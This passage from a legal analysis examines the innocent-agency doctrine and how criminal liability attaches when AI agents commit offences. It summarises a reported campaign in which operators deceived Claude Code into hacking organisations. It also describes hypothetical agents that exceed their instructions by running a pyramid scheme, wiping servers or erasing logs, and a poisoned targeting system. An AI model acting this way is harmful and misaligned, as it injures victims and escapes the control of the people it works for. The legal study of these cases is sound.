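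Alldridge argues that the limits are more than technical. A statute is supposed to give people fair warning, through its words, of what it punishes. If a court reads "sell" to include writing a prescription, or "enter" to include sending in a dog, the words no longer give that warning. An English court also rejected such a broad reading in 1911, in a case under a statute on trespassing in pursuit of game. It held that a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered the land.

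Whether an offence is nonproxyable depends heavily on how the legislature drafted it. The federal false statement offence is not limited to people who are under oath or hold a particular office, so B's case raises little difficulty. If the offence applied only to the officer responsible for signing certificates, B would probably escape liability under the Australian section but not under § 2(b).

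### Alldridge's case against the doctrine

Alldridge's main objection is that the doctrine of innocent agency is unnecessary in cases where it works and false in cases where it seems necessary. He separates offences defined by a result, such as murder, from those defined by conduct, such as theft or burglary.

For a result offence, ordinary causation is enough. The mother in *Michael* handed over the laudanum with intent to kill, and the baby died because of it. A court can convict her for her own act without pretending that the boy's act was hers. The same is true of someone who posts a letter bomb.

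For a conduct offence, the go-between performs the act that the statute forbids. In Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, Fagin sends out children to steal handkerchiefs. If a child is too young to commit a crime, the doctrine makes Fagin the thief when the child takes the handkerchief. Alldridge thinks a theft charge misdescribes what Fagin did, which was to arrange thefts and handle stolen goods. The principle of legality allows the state to punish people only for conduct that an existing offence covers, and in his view a court may not convict someone of one thing because he did something else equally bad.

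The doctrine also leaves it uncertain when D must have the guilty mind. The law normally requires it at the time of the act, but Fagin may be asleep when the child takes a handkerchief. If a court looks instead at Fagin's state of mind when he sent the child out, it is asking what crimes he contemplated, as it would for an accessory. The problem is worse for burglary because the intruder must intend a further offence, such as theft, when entering. If a child, a trained monkey or a robot climbs through the window, the person who sent it may be thinking of something else then.

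This argument is less persuasive for simple offences. A poisoner can also be asleep when the victim drinks, but her guilt depends on her state of mind when she set the poison out, and Fagin's could depend on his when he sent the child out. Alldridge acknowledges that the Model Penal Code resolves the question this way. The difficulty remains for offences like burglary, whose definition requires the intent at a particular moment.

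Alldridge would instead abandon the old rule that an accessory needs a guilty perpetrator, and require only that someone broke the rule the offence lays down. On this view, Cogan broke the rule against intercourse without consent, and his mistake excused only Cogan. Leak was therefore an accessory to rape, and courts need not pretend that he did the act himself.

This works less well when the go-between's ignorance affects whether anyone broke a rule. In *R v. Kemp and Else* (1964), Else, the supposed groom, arranged a mock wedding to deceive the bride's mother. Kemp put on a cassock and conducted the ceremony, thinking everyone present knew it was a charade. The offence was conducting a marriage while falsely pretending to be a priest. The court quashed Kemp's conviction and held that Else could not be guilty unless Kemp was. Alldridge thinks Kemp was no more pretending to be a priest than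 an actor would be, and that Else was probably not guilty either. Lanham would have convicted Else for causing the forbidden act.

The same doubt applies to B's removal of the file. If the law forbids false statements to the government and requires knowledge only for punishment, A broke the rule and B can be an accessory. But if the law forbids lying, A did nothing wrong, and Alldridge's approach may leave B unpunished. A court applying § 2(b) would not have to choose between these readings.

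### Williams's defence

Glanville Williams had described the doctrine as the law's way out of a logical difficulty. There can be no accessory without a principal, but an apparent accessory may turn out to be the principal. Williams (1992) defended this position against Alldridge in *Innocent Agency and Causation*. On his account, the doctrine makes D the perpetrator, not an accessory to something that was not a crime, and courts should use it only where they can properly regard the other person's act as D's. Where they cannot, ordinary causation may fill the gap, so there is no need to choose between innocent agency and causation.

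Alldridge replied the same year in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation* (1992), accusing Williams of analysing the poisoning cases with an unorthodox view of how act and mental state relate. English procedure allows prosecutors to charge an accessory as if he were the perpetrator, but this rule concerns how the charge is worded, and someone must still generally have committed the crime.

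The two men disagree less about results than about labels, at least for murder, where both would convict the mother in *Michael*. Williams's version avoids much of the objection about legality by confining the doctrine to acts that can fairly be called D's own. But that limit is vague, and asking whether an act can be "regarded as" D's nearly restates the question. Causation gives a court more guidance, and it also covers people who act against D's wishes. Lanham describes American cases in which a bank robber used a hostage as a shield and a law officer accidentally shot the hostage. The officer was trying to stop the robber, so it would be absurd to call him the robber's agent, but the robber had plainly caused the death.

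The strength of Alldridge's objection about legality also depends on whether the rule comes from common law or statute. He accepts that once a statute makes it an offence to cause another person's forbidden act, prosecutors no longer have to allege anything untrue. The objection is therefore strong against a court that stretches the common law, as the Court of Appeal was prepared to do with Leak, but much weaker against § 2(b) or section 11.3. His main argument against such statutes is that they are complicated and unnecessary.

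### Proposed repairs

The Law Commission's draft criminal code of 1989 would have made D a principal whenever D procured, assisted or encouraged an act by someone who was under ten, lacked the required fault or had a defence. Alldridge objected that this turned helpers into perpetrators. English law does not convict people as accomplices to an offence that exists to protect them, but under the draft such a person could become a principal if the other person had a defence. Prosecutors and juries would also have had to settle the other person's guilt before they knew whether D was a principal or an accessory. Alldridge preferred a Canadian draft that made it a crime to help, advise, incite or use another person to commit a crime. Under that wording, D's liability stays the same whether or not the other person is guilty.

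In 2007 the Law Commission proposed a narrower rule. D would be guilty as a principal if D intended someone to do the forbidden act, caused the go-between to do it, and had the fault required for the offence. The go-between would have to be under ten years old, be insane, or lack the required fault. People acting under threats would no longer count as innocent agents, because they know what they are doing. D would usually still be guilty as an accessory to what they did.

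The proposal would also apply to a go-between who is guilty of a less serious offence. If D hires men to injure someone badly but the men intend only minor harm, they are innocent agents for the more serious offence, and D can be guilty of it as a principal. English courts once limited the instigator's guilt to that of the attackers, but the House of Lords disapproved of this in 1987.

The table compares the rules on the problem of status.

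| Rule | What D must do | Can D be guilty of an offence that only someone else could commit personally? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | Procure the conduct | No |
| 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), since 1951 | Wilfully cause the act | Yes |
| Model Penal Code, § 2.06 | Cause an innocent or irresponsible person to act | Yes, unless that defeats the purpose of exempting D |
| Law Commission proposal, 2007 | Intend and cause the act | Yes |

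The most important limit in the 2007 proposal is the requirement of intention. The Law Commission imagines a man who leaves a loaded shotgun on the kitchen table, where his seven-year-old son picks it up and accidentally kills the postman. The man did not act through his son, because he did not intend the boy to do anything. His own carelessness with the gun may still make him guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence. The Commission had taken a wider view in 1989, and Alldridge thinks the history of the common law does not support restricting the rule to intended acts. He would ask only whether the defendant had the fault that the offence requires, which for some offences is recklessness.

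Even when D intended the errand, D is not always liable for what goes wrong. In another of the Commission's examples, a father gives his six-year-old son money to buy milk, and the boy takes the milk without paying. The father intended and caused the boy to bring back the milk, but the father is not guilty of theft because he was not dishonest. By contrast, a man who promises a nine-year-old boy a present for stealing his grandmother's video recorder is guilty even if the boy can't find it and takes a digital radio instead, because the man intended a theft and the boy carried one out. If the boy had set fire to her house in frustration, the man would not be guilty of arson.

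## Whether an AI agent can be the innocent agent

In the poisoning cases, the go-between was a child or a helper who knew nothing about the poison. Hallevy put an AI system in that position in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Under his model of perpetration via another, the system performs the forbidden act, and the person who programmed or used it to commit the offence is the perpetrator. He also proposed a model for offences that are a natural and probable consequence of what someone did, and another that would make the system itself liable.

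Kingston (2018) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* that software, like a child or an animal, lacks the capacity for a guilty mind, so its programmer or user takes the place of the person who instructed the child or animal. The innocent-agent model does not depend on any theory of machine minds. As Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* puts it, the model gives the system no human attributes.

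Mukherjee and Chang call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent because it can act with great independence but cannot be guilty. They rely on 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) and the Model Penal Code. The Code applies to someone who causes an innocent or irresponsible *person* to act, but Mukherjee and Chang themselves say that AI is not a legal person. The federal statute does not expressly require a person to perform the act that the defendant causes, so it can more easily cover an act by software.

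### The view that a machine is only a tool

One view is that an AI agent is a tool, so a person who uses one to commit a crime commits it directly, just as a burglar who drills open a safe opens it himself. Innocent agency is then unnecessary. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, says an AI system is an instrument, rather than something used "like an instrument". He would treat the user as a direct perpetrator, though he thinks the label matters little because the user is a perpetrator either way.

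Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that prosecutors can charge the user directly if the AI is merely a tool. They think innocent agency suits a system that is more like a child, whose own behaviour might otherwise break the causal chain between the user and the harm. Other writers also distinguish machines by how independently they work. Hallevy's *I, Robot- I, Criminal* equates robots used as mere tools with screwdrivers or telephones, but distinguishes "thinking machines" from them. The German scholar Gerhard Seher, quoted in Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, regards devices with fixed programs as tools and thinks the question of a separate role in criminal law arises only for systems that learn or decide for themselves.

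An AI agent counts as independent under Seher's distinction, but unpredictability alone is a weak reason to stop calling something a tool. An arsonist cannot predict where a forest fire will spread, yet the fire is not considered his agent. A better reason is that an AI agent selects the means to a goal, which makes it plausible to say that the agent's choice, and not the user's, caused the harm.

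The choice between the two views makes no difference to murder, which requires only that the defendant cause a death with the necessary state of mind. It also makes little difference to most computer crimes, because people have always gained unauthorised access to computers by running software. It matters more for offences whose definition seems to require a personal act. In the 1911 English case, a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered it. A prosecutor who regards a burglar's robot as a tool would compare it to a pole pushed through a window and say the burglar entered with it. On the innocent agency view, the robot entered and the law treats its entry as the burglar's.

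The choice also matters where a statute limits innocent agency to human go-betweens. The Australian section covers someone who "procures conduct of another person", so it does not seem to cover software. A defendant might then argue that he did not act through another person, because his AI agent is not one, and that he did not act himself, because the agent is too independent to be a tool. A court should reject this argument, because the law needed a special rule for human go-betweens only because people make their own choices and can be guilty of crimes. If an AI agent is not enough like a person for that rule to apply, there is little reason to treat its choices as if a person had made them.

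Neither view helps with offences that only someone with a particular status can commit. In the American gun case, the duty to keep records belonged to the licensed dealer, not his son. If the dealer had left the records to an AI agent and the son had tampered with it, the agent would only have omitted the entry. It has no licence, and it cannot hold public office, marry or take an oath. The prosecution would still have to rely on the dealer's duty.

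### A user who orders the crime

Suppose employee A knows about the conflict of interest and tells the AI agent to write a certificate denying the conflict and send it to the government. A is guilty on either view. According to Just Security, the use of AI leaves the analysis of a user's liability essentially unchanged. Krook also thinks such a user would be liable, but as an accessory or for conspiracy. A is better described as the perpetrator, because an accessory traditionally needs a guilty perpetrator and a conspirator needs another person to agree with.

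A can be guilty without choosing the method. The mother in *Michael* was guilty of murder although the laudanum reached her baby in a way she had not planned. Similarly, a user who tells an agent to get into a rival's email account by any means available intends the unauthorised access, even if he could not explain how the agent got in.

It may be harder to prove what the user wanted. Kingston describes a British teenager accused of a cyberattack who said that a Trojan, a type of malicious program, had launched it from his computer and then erased itself. The jury could not exclude this and acquitted him. A user could claim that an AI agent committed the crime on its own initiative, which will be more believable if the agent is known to exceed its instructions. But unlike the supposed Trojan, an agent often leaves a record of its user's prompts, and Krook notes that prosecutors may be able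 to use them as evidence.

The developer of a general-purpose agent is not guilty just because a user told the agent to commit a crime. Prosecutors would normally have to show that the developer meant to assist the crime. Just Security compares the prosecutions of Backpage, a classified advertising site, and FedEx. Backpage staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx carried parcels for suspect online pharmacies on the same terms as for other customers, and the government dropped the case four days into the trial. A company that sells an ordinary AI agent is more like FedEx, while one that adapts its agent for fraudsters is more like Backpage.

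### A user who deceives the agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September of that year. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. It misrepresented its purpose to the model, which Anthropic trains to avoid harmful behaviour. The model then found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and extracted private data.

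This resembles *Butt*, the case of the deceived bookkeeper, except that in *Butt* the deception determined who the perpetrator was. If the bookkeeper had known the truth, he would have been guilty, and the man who gave him the false figures would have been his accomplice. Claude could not have been guilty whatever the operators told it, so they would have been perpetrators even if they had described their plan honestly and Claude had gone along with it.

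A prosecutor can still use the deception as evidence of intent, because people seldom disguise a purpose they believe is legitimate. The prosecutor can also use it to answer any argument that the model's own choice broke the causal chain, since on Sanford Kadish's account a choice based on false information does not break the chain.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, so the operators could not have approved each one. They are no less guilty for that, because they chose the targets and built the system that attacked them. The model also made mistakes, sometimes inventing passwords or presenting public information as secret. If an intrusion failed, the operators could still be guilty of an attempt, because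 they intended it to succeed.

### Control in international criminal law

International criminal law has its own version of acting through someone else, which does not require the go-between to be innocent. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, covers a person who commits a crime through another "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Coco explains that courts have applied this to defendants who used an innocent agent, a fully responsible person or a whole organisation as their tool. The theory comes from the German idea of the "man behind", who is a perpetrator because he controls those who carry out the crime.

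Some scholars think the rule suits people who commit crimes through AI systems. In one of Coco's examples, a cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts an enemy targeting system's training data so that the system mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy unknowingly deploys the corrupted system, which attacks hospitals and shelters as the specialist intended. Coco would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, assuming that corrupting the data counts as an attack. He notes that another scholar, Marco Sassòli, sees such a case as perpetration through another.

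A prosecutor might not need to settle that disagreement, because the enemy commanders, who are undoubtedly people, were also deceived. The harder question is whether the specialist controlled them. He could not order them to launch anything, but he had determined what their system would recognise as a target.

Coco's second example is a general who has the authority but not the intent. He sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows it has previously mistaken civilians for fighters, and it destroys a school. The general could have prevented the launch, but he did not decide that the weapon should attack a school, so a person can control a machine without controlling the crime it commits. Bo, writing about autonomous cars and weapons, similarly ties a programmer's responsibility to control over the technology, and warns that some programmers may escape liability because of the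 technology's inherent risks.

The general may also lack the required state of mind, because the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person who knows that a consequence will happen in the ordinary course of events counts as intending it, but an occasional error does not make an attack on a school that certain. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians. Coco thinks the general could be guilty as a perpetrator if that standard applied.

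### An agent given a lawful goal

Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to help run it. The user comes back weeks later and is horrified. He never wanted a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent is not a legal person.

Innocent agency fails here at the first step, because nobody behind the agent has the state of mind the offence requires. According to Abbott and Sarch, the person behind the act must intend the prohibited result or at least know that the go-between will cause it. The doctrine can attribute the agent's conduct to the user, but it cannot give him a guilty mind, just as it could not give one to a man who, like the courier he sent, believed the parcel contained books.

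The same is true when A asks for the paperwork to be finished by Friday and the agent signs and sends a false certificate. A court might decide that A made the statement in it, but A still did not know it was false. A is in the same position as the father in the Law Commission's example, whose son took the milk without paying.

Krook suggests that when an AI agent commits a different crime from the one its user wanted, the user should generally answer for a larger crime of the same kind, but not for an unrelated one they neither intended nor foresaw. He relies on the test from a 1985 decision, which was whether the defendant foresaw the further crime as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that test in *R v Jogee* (2016). In English law, a jury may now infer intent from foresight, but foresight does not replace intent.

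### Hallevy's natural and probable consequences

Hallevy's second model is meant to cover people who did not intend the offence that the AI system committed. He borrowed its name from a rule of American accomplice law. Under that rule, someone who helps with a theft is also guilty of a murder the thief goes on to commit, if the murder was a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the theft. Abbott and Sarch report that Hallevy applies the idea both to users who planned a crime but whose system departed from the plan, and to careless users or programmers who planned no crime.

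Kingston repeats Hallevy's example of a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory. The robot supposedly identified a worker as a threat to its mission, calculated that the best way to remove him was to push him into another machine, and killed him. The account seems to attribute far more reasoning to the robot than it had, but it is useful as a hypothetical. The robot's programmers did not want anybody dead, so they did not commit murder through it. They may still have been careless if they never considered how it would respond to a person in its way.

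The main objection to the model is that it treats carelessness as intent. Suppose a user tells an agent to steal a rival's customer list, and the agent also wipes the rival's server to hide the theft. If the accomplice rule applied, the user could be guilty of deliberately destroying the data because a reasonable person would have foreseen it, even if he never thought of it.

A defender of the rule can reply that the user chose to commit a crime and took the risk that it would go further than he planned. That may justify a heavier sentence for the theft, but it does not show that he meant to destroy anything. The Model Penal Code omits the rule for accomplices, and *Jogee* limits how far English courts can go in this direction.

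Abbott and Sarch find Hallevy's label odd for someone who planned no crime, because there is no original offence from which the further one could follow. They would instead use ordinary offences of recklessness and negligence. A developer who foresees a serious and unjustified risk that an AI system will kill somebody could be guilty of reckless homicide. If the developer should have foreseen the risk but did not, a lesser homicide charge may be available. This avoids the objection, because a careless person would be convicted only of an offence for which carelessness is enough.

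Abbott and Sarch conclude that the criminal law has no gap for reasonably foreseeable harms. That is more convincing for deaths, fires and property damage than for dishonesty, because nobody commits theft or knowingly makes a false statement through carelessness. Abbott and Sarch suggest that legislatures could create reckless or negligent versions of offences such as theft, but that would change the law. Kingston is more cautious and thinks it may be impossible to prosecute offences that require knowledge if the program was built for a lawful purpose.

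### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Recklessness requires the user or developer to have been aware of the danger. When Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire, the prosecution argued that executives had known of the defect and put cost savings first. The jury acquitted the company. According to Just Security, a general awareness that AI can cause harm is unlikely to make a developer guilty, and prosecutors would probably need evidence closer to that in the case of Marjorie Knoller, who received repeated, specific warnings about her dogs.

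The number of tasks complicates this. Suppose a company knows from testing that its agent breaks the law in one of every 1,000 tasks, and gives it 10,000 tasks a year. The expected number of offences is ten, and if the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one is more than 99.99 percent. The company is practically certain that its agent will commit an offence sometime that year, but the chance for any particular task is only 0.1 percent.

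The company's fault is better judged by asking whether it was reckless, which depends on how serious the offences were, how useful the agent was, and whether the company could easily have prevented them. A prosecutor might say that the company knowingly caused the offences, since practical certainty normally counts as knowledge. But criminal law does not usually treat large projects this way. If a builder is nearly sure that some worker will die during ten years of tunnelling, nobody considers him a murderer when one does.

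A person who is wilfully blind can be convicted of an offence that requires knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a user who exploits an AI system known to be risky may be negligent or wilfully blind. These are very different degrees of fault, and using a risky system is not enough for wilful blindness. The case for wilful blindness is much stronger against a manager who tells an agent to obtain a competitor's prices, thinks it will very probably break into the competitor's computers, and turns off its reports so that he will not find out.

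Timing is still a problem, because the usual wilfully blind defendant avoids checking something that is already true, such as whether a suitcase contains drugs. When the manager starts the agent, it has not yet broken into anything, so there is no fact for him to discover. Wilful blindness fits better once the agent is working and he refuses to look at what it is doing.

Here too, critics can object that the law treats something as knowledge when it is not. The usual reply is that wilful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge. That works for the manager but not for a user who never suspected anything, because a court that called him wilfully blind would in fact be punishing him for carelessness.

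The table applies American rules to an agent given a lawful goal, on the assumption that the agent's act can be attributed to the user.

| The user's state of mind | If the agent causes a death | If the agent sends the government a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Had no reason to expect danger | No offence | No offence |
| Should have noticed a serious risk but did not | Negligent homicide | No offence |
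| Knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Manslaughter | Not guilty of a knowing false statement |
| Thought the offence highly probable and avoided finding out | Manslaughter, but murder is doubtful | May count as knowledge |
| Was practically certain that this offence would happen | Murder | Has knowledge |

Even in the last two rows, the federal false statement offence would also require proof that the user acted willfully.

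### An agent that states the act is wrong

An AI agent might write in its working notes that it has no permission to enter a server and that doing so would be illegal, and then enter it. The bookkeeper in *Butt* would not have been innocent if he had written such a note about the false figures.

Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court could decide whether an AI system knew something by looking for a pattern of behaviour, such as whether the system answers correctly when asked about it, acts as though it were true, and changes its plans on learning that it is false. To decide whether the system intended a result, the court could ask whether it adjusts its conduct to make that result more likely. A single sentence in the agent's notes would not establish knowledge or intent. The case would be stronger if the agent tried another way in when the first failed and then deleted the record of its visit.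 Abbott and Sarch think the law could in principle treat a system as culpable if it could take account of legal requirements and acted against them.

A go-between can understand that an act is wrong and still be innocent under this doctrine. If a man persuades a nine-year-old boy to steal his grandmother's video recorder, the boy probably knows that stealing is wrong. The man is still guilty as the perpetrator, because the law treats the boy as incapable of crime. An AI agent is also incapable of crime as long as it is not a legal person, even if it writes in its notes that the act is wrong.

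A court that applied Kadish's account of causation literally might find that the agent, because it appeared to understand the order, made an informed choice that broke the causal chain between the user and the crime. A user who had ordered the crime would then not be the perpetrator, and on the traditional view he would not be an accomplice either, because the agent could not be guilty. He would escape liability because the agent seemed to understand his order and obeyed it, which is a good reason not to let the agent's choice break the chain. The international rule avoids this problem because it makes liability depend on whether the defendant controlled the go-between, not on whether the go-between was innocent.

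When the user's goal was lawful, the agent's notes matter mainly for what the people responsible for it learned from them. If A reads a warning that the certificate is false and approves it anyway, A can be guilty of making the false statement, because A knew it was false. If A sees the warning only after the agent has sent the certificate, it doesn't show what A knew when the statement was made. Coco adds that a user who has a legal duty to stop a system, realises that it is committing crimes and deliberately lets it continue may be guilty by omission.

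If nobody read the notes, Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as having constructive knowledge of a risk that its own system had identified. That could support a civil negligence claim, but it would not show that anyone at the developer actually knew about the risk. Most developers could not read every note their agents write. A developer that had read hundreds of similar warnings and released the agent unchanged would be easier to convict of an offence based on recklessness.

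## When AI agents recruit people or cross company boundaries

An AI agent can hire people to do part of a task, and several companies can share responsibility for a single agent. As a result, the person who performs a criminal act may be unaware of the plan, and the people who know something about it may work for different employers. Judges did not develop the doctrines of innocent agency and collective knowledge with these cases in mind.

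### A marketplace where software hires people

RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people, known as taskers. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the jobs include attending meetings, photographing places and delivering items.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. Ninety-nine of them came through channels meant for software, and one account had posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. That suggests automation, but people can use these channels too, and the study does not rule out a human behind any of the accounts.

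Taskers could not reliably tell who was hiring them, because 300 of the 303 posts were labelled as posted by a human. They also saw only the description of their own task. The study classed most posts as harmless, but some asked people to open email accounts in bulk or to pose as someone else in job interviews. The study counts 35 abusive posts across its six categories of abuse but 51 in its test of screening rules, so the individual posts are better evidence than the totals.

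### The pyramid scheme, party by party

In Krook's pyramid scheme example, a user asks an agent to make lots of money. The agent draws up a plan and an accounting structure, then uses a freelancing site to hire people who set up a company, arrange its financing and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme has weekly gatherings and a small cult, and the language model has written a religion to inspire followers.

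The user is not guilty at first, because he wanted only lawful profit. He becomes guilty if he discovers the scheme, lets the meetings continue and keeps the money, because he is then running it knowingly.

If an investor hires a manager who secretly sets up a pyramid scheme, the manager is guilty even if the investor is not. When software replaces the manager, nobody holds that position, so the long-standing law on hiring people to make money doesn't settle who is guilty.

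Krook also considers the developer not liable, because it did not foresee the scheme. Krook assumes this for the example, but evidence could disprove it in a real case. A developer that had seen its agent set up frauds during testing might be reckless, although recklessness would not be enough for an offence that requires dishonesty or knowledge.

The taskers' liability depends on what each of them knew. Suppose one registers the company, another books a hall, and a third chairs the weekly meetings. The first two do ordinary jobs and may learn nothing more. The chair hears recruits being told that their income will come from the fees of people they bring in. Under the English rule Krook relies on, from *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a helper is liable only if he knows the essential facts that make up the offence. He does not have to know that those facts are criminal, so the chair cannot avoid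 liability by saying he thought such schemes were legal.

If the chair himself promotes the scheme, he may be guilty as a perpetrator, even though the agent who hired him cannot be prosecuted. It is less clear whether a tasker who knows everything but only books the hall is guilty. He is an accessory, and on the traditional view an accessory cannot be guilty without a guilty perpetrator. Krook says an accessory can be guilty even if the perpetrator is not, but in Cogan and Leak a human being had at least performed the forbidden act. If the agent ran the scheme and every other tasker was honest, no human performed the forbidden act here. The hall-booker cannot have conspired with the agent either, because conspiracy requires an agreement with another person. He might therefore escape liability even though he is the only person involved with a guilty mind.

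### When there is no guilty person behind the software

In *Michael*, the law treated the five-year-old boy's act as that of the baby's mother, who had supplied the poison and wanted the baby dead. The same reasoning works if a user orders a pyramid scheme and his AI agent recruits honest taskers. The user is still the guilty person behind the scheme, even though there are now two go-betweens, one software and one human.

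Hiring a tasker may even help the prosecution, because a tasker is a person. The Model Penal Code and the Australian Criminal Code refer to causing or procuring another *person* to act, so they are hard to apply when software does everything. However, the user may not have known that the agent would hire anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account called "Cursor Agent" that posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a code editor, and they suggest that programmers may not always know when a coding assistant outsources work. Under the Law Commission's 2007 proposal, the defendant must intend the go-between to do the forbidden act, and a user who expected the software to do everything could deny intending that.

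If the user wanted only lawful profit, innocent agency cannot make anyone guilty. The human tasker is now the innocent agent, and the software takes the place of the person who deceived him. In the older cases, the deceiver knew the truth and meant to hide it. An AI agent can tell a tasker that a pyramid scheme is an ordinary sales business without any human knowing that this is false. The doctrine still explains why the tasker is innocent, but a court has no guilty person to whom it can attribute his act.

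### An unidentified user or a team of agents

In Krook's next scenario, a user hides behind a shell company or a service that conceals his internet connection, or runs an openly available model that needs no account. Krook counts this user as not liable. That confuses guilt with proof, since a masked burglar is guilty even if the police never find him.

Even if the police find the agent's user, without his prompts they may be unable to tell whether he ordered the crime or the agent exceeded its instructions. The tasker may be the only person they can identify, and Krook warns that this gives them a strong incentive to find a way of holding the tasker responsible. The agent's messages to the tasker could help establish what happened. Krook imagines one in which the agent explains that its human asked for one thing but it has decided to ask for another. Such a message would help the user's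 defence, although a criminal user could have told the agent to write it.

In the scenario with a team of agents, a user instructs several agents, which instruct other agents that hire taskers. The agents and taskers in each branch have information about only their part of the work. A user who assembled the team to commit a crime is still guilty, because he intended the result. A user with a lawful purpose is even further removed from the crime than the user in the pyramid scheme. If the agents come from different developers, each developer may be able to show that its agent behaved safely when tested alone.

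Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that agents that learn from and adapt to one another can produce fraud or manipulation, sometimes without direct human intervention. He calls an agent's behaviour criminal if criminal law prohibits that kind of behaviour. A criminologist using this definition could record a fraud even when a court could convict nobody.

Krook considers five scenarios, including a user who deliberately orders a crime and a group of users acting together. Help Net Security reports his tally for the user, agent, developer and tasker in each. Of the 20 results, one is clear liability, ten depend on the person's mental state, and nine are no liability. The tally makes the responsibility gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine no-liability results are for the AI agent itself, one per scenario. A scenario also has no responsibility gap if even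 one person, such as the user or tasker, is guilty.

### When a tasker's suspicion counts as knowledge

Some taskers can tell from the job post that they would be helping to do something wrong. One RentAHuman post offered $60 an hour to someone who would take another person's place in job interviews and daily team meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Anyone who accepted would know the employer was being deceived. By contrast, a tasker who phoned a public library and reported what the staff said would have had little reason to suspect anything.

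Another post offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform. If a tasker thought someone would very likely use the account for fraud, and avoided asking because he did not want to know, an American court could treat that as wilful blindness, and so as knowledge, under *United States v. Jewell* (1976), which Mukherjee and Chang cite. A tasker who only felt uneasy about the job might have been reckless, but would not have had knowledge of the fraud.

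The suspicion must concern the crime. A tasker can suspect that his client is an AI agent without suspecting fraud. If he asks what the account is for and is told a plausible lie, he has tried to find out, and an honest mistake can protect him, as it protected Cogan. If the answer makes no sense and he takes the money anyway, a jury may doubt that he believed it.

Dividing up the work removes many of the usual warning signs. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 posts with only one false alarm. The rule for payment or contact outside the platform flagged 18 posts. A prosecutor could use that kind of sign to argue that a tasker must have been suspicious. But the researchers compared hundreds of posts, while the tasker may have read only one, so the results are better evidence of what the platform could have discovered.

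Even if ten taskers each know one incriminating fact, combining those facts does not make any tasker guilty. The collective knowledge doctrine attributes the combined knowledge to a company, so it could help prosecutors only if the AI agent was working for a company and the taskers counted as that company's staff or agents.

### Knowledge divided among companies

Suppose the company in the certificate example rents its AI agent from a software company, which built the agent on another developer's model. Employee A signs the certificate. A technician at the software company saw the page showing the conflict of interest while fixing a fault. The developer's engineers know that the model sometimes leaves out facts that would stop it from completing a form. Together, these people know enough to show that the certificate is false and explain how the error happened, but no single company has all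 of this information.

If all three groups worked for one company, a court that accepted the collective knowledge doctrine could combine what they knew. But the cases behind the doctrine, from those involving trucking companies to Bank of New England, each concerned one company and its own employees. The First Circuit's reasoning about what employees learn at work does not explain why the signing company should be treated as knowing what another company's technician saw.

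One argument for going further is that if a company should not escape liability by dividing knowledge among its departments, it seems odd to let it do so by outsourcing them. But attributing the companies' combined knowledge to all three would make each responsible for facts it had no right to obtain. The software company may owe its other clients confidentiality, and the developer may have thousands of customers whose files it never sees.

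The companies could be liable for conspiracy if they had agreed to commit the offence. Courts can infer an agreement from conduct, as the civil litigation over RealPage shows. Competing landlords allegedly gave RealPage confidential data, and its software recommended rents to them. In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee refused to dismiss claims that handing pricing decisions to a common system amounted to an unlawful agreement. Mukherjee and Chang present this as several parties acting through one system. The landlords allegedly knew they were taking part in a shared arrangement, whereas the companies behind the false certificate agreed only to buy and sell software, so a conspiracy charge against them would fail.

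Agency law may also help. One company can be another's agent if both agree that it will act on the other's behalf and under its control. What the agent learns in that work can normally count as the knowledge of the other company, its principal. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed job applicants to argue that Workday, a software company, was the agent of employers that had delegated hiring decisions to its screening tools. The case concerned civil discrimination claims that did not require proof of intent, and the court did not decide whether the claims were true. But similar reasoning might let a court attribute the technician's knowledge to the company that signed the certificate. It would be less likely to apply to the developer, which supplies a general model and does not act under the signing company's control. It also would not normally make the software company responsible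 for everything its client knew.

Otherwise, courts or legislatures would need a new rule. They would have to decide which company to treat as having the combined knowledge and explain why that company was to blame for not having all of it. One possible basis is Sarch's rule about managers who obstruct information. If a senior manager had arranged for a supplier to keep quiet to avoid liability, the company could count as knowing what the supplier would otherwise have told it. That would cover deliberate ignorance across company boundaries, but not ordinary outsourcing.

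### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a different way to connect several companies to the same harm. They call it Operational Agency. A court would examine how an AI system was designed and how it behaved, then use that evidence to assess the people and companies responsible for it. They call this a "permeable legal fiction" because the court would look through the system to human choices, without treating the system as a legal person. It would use three proxies:

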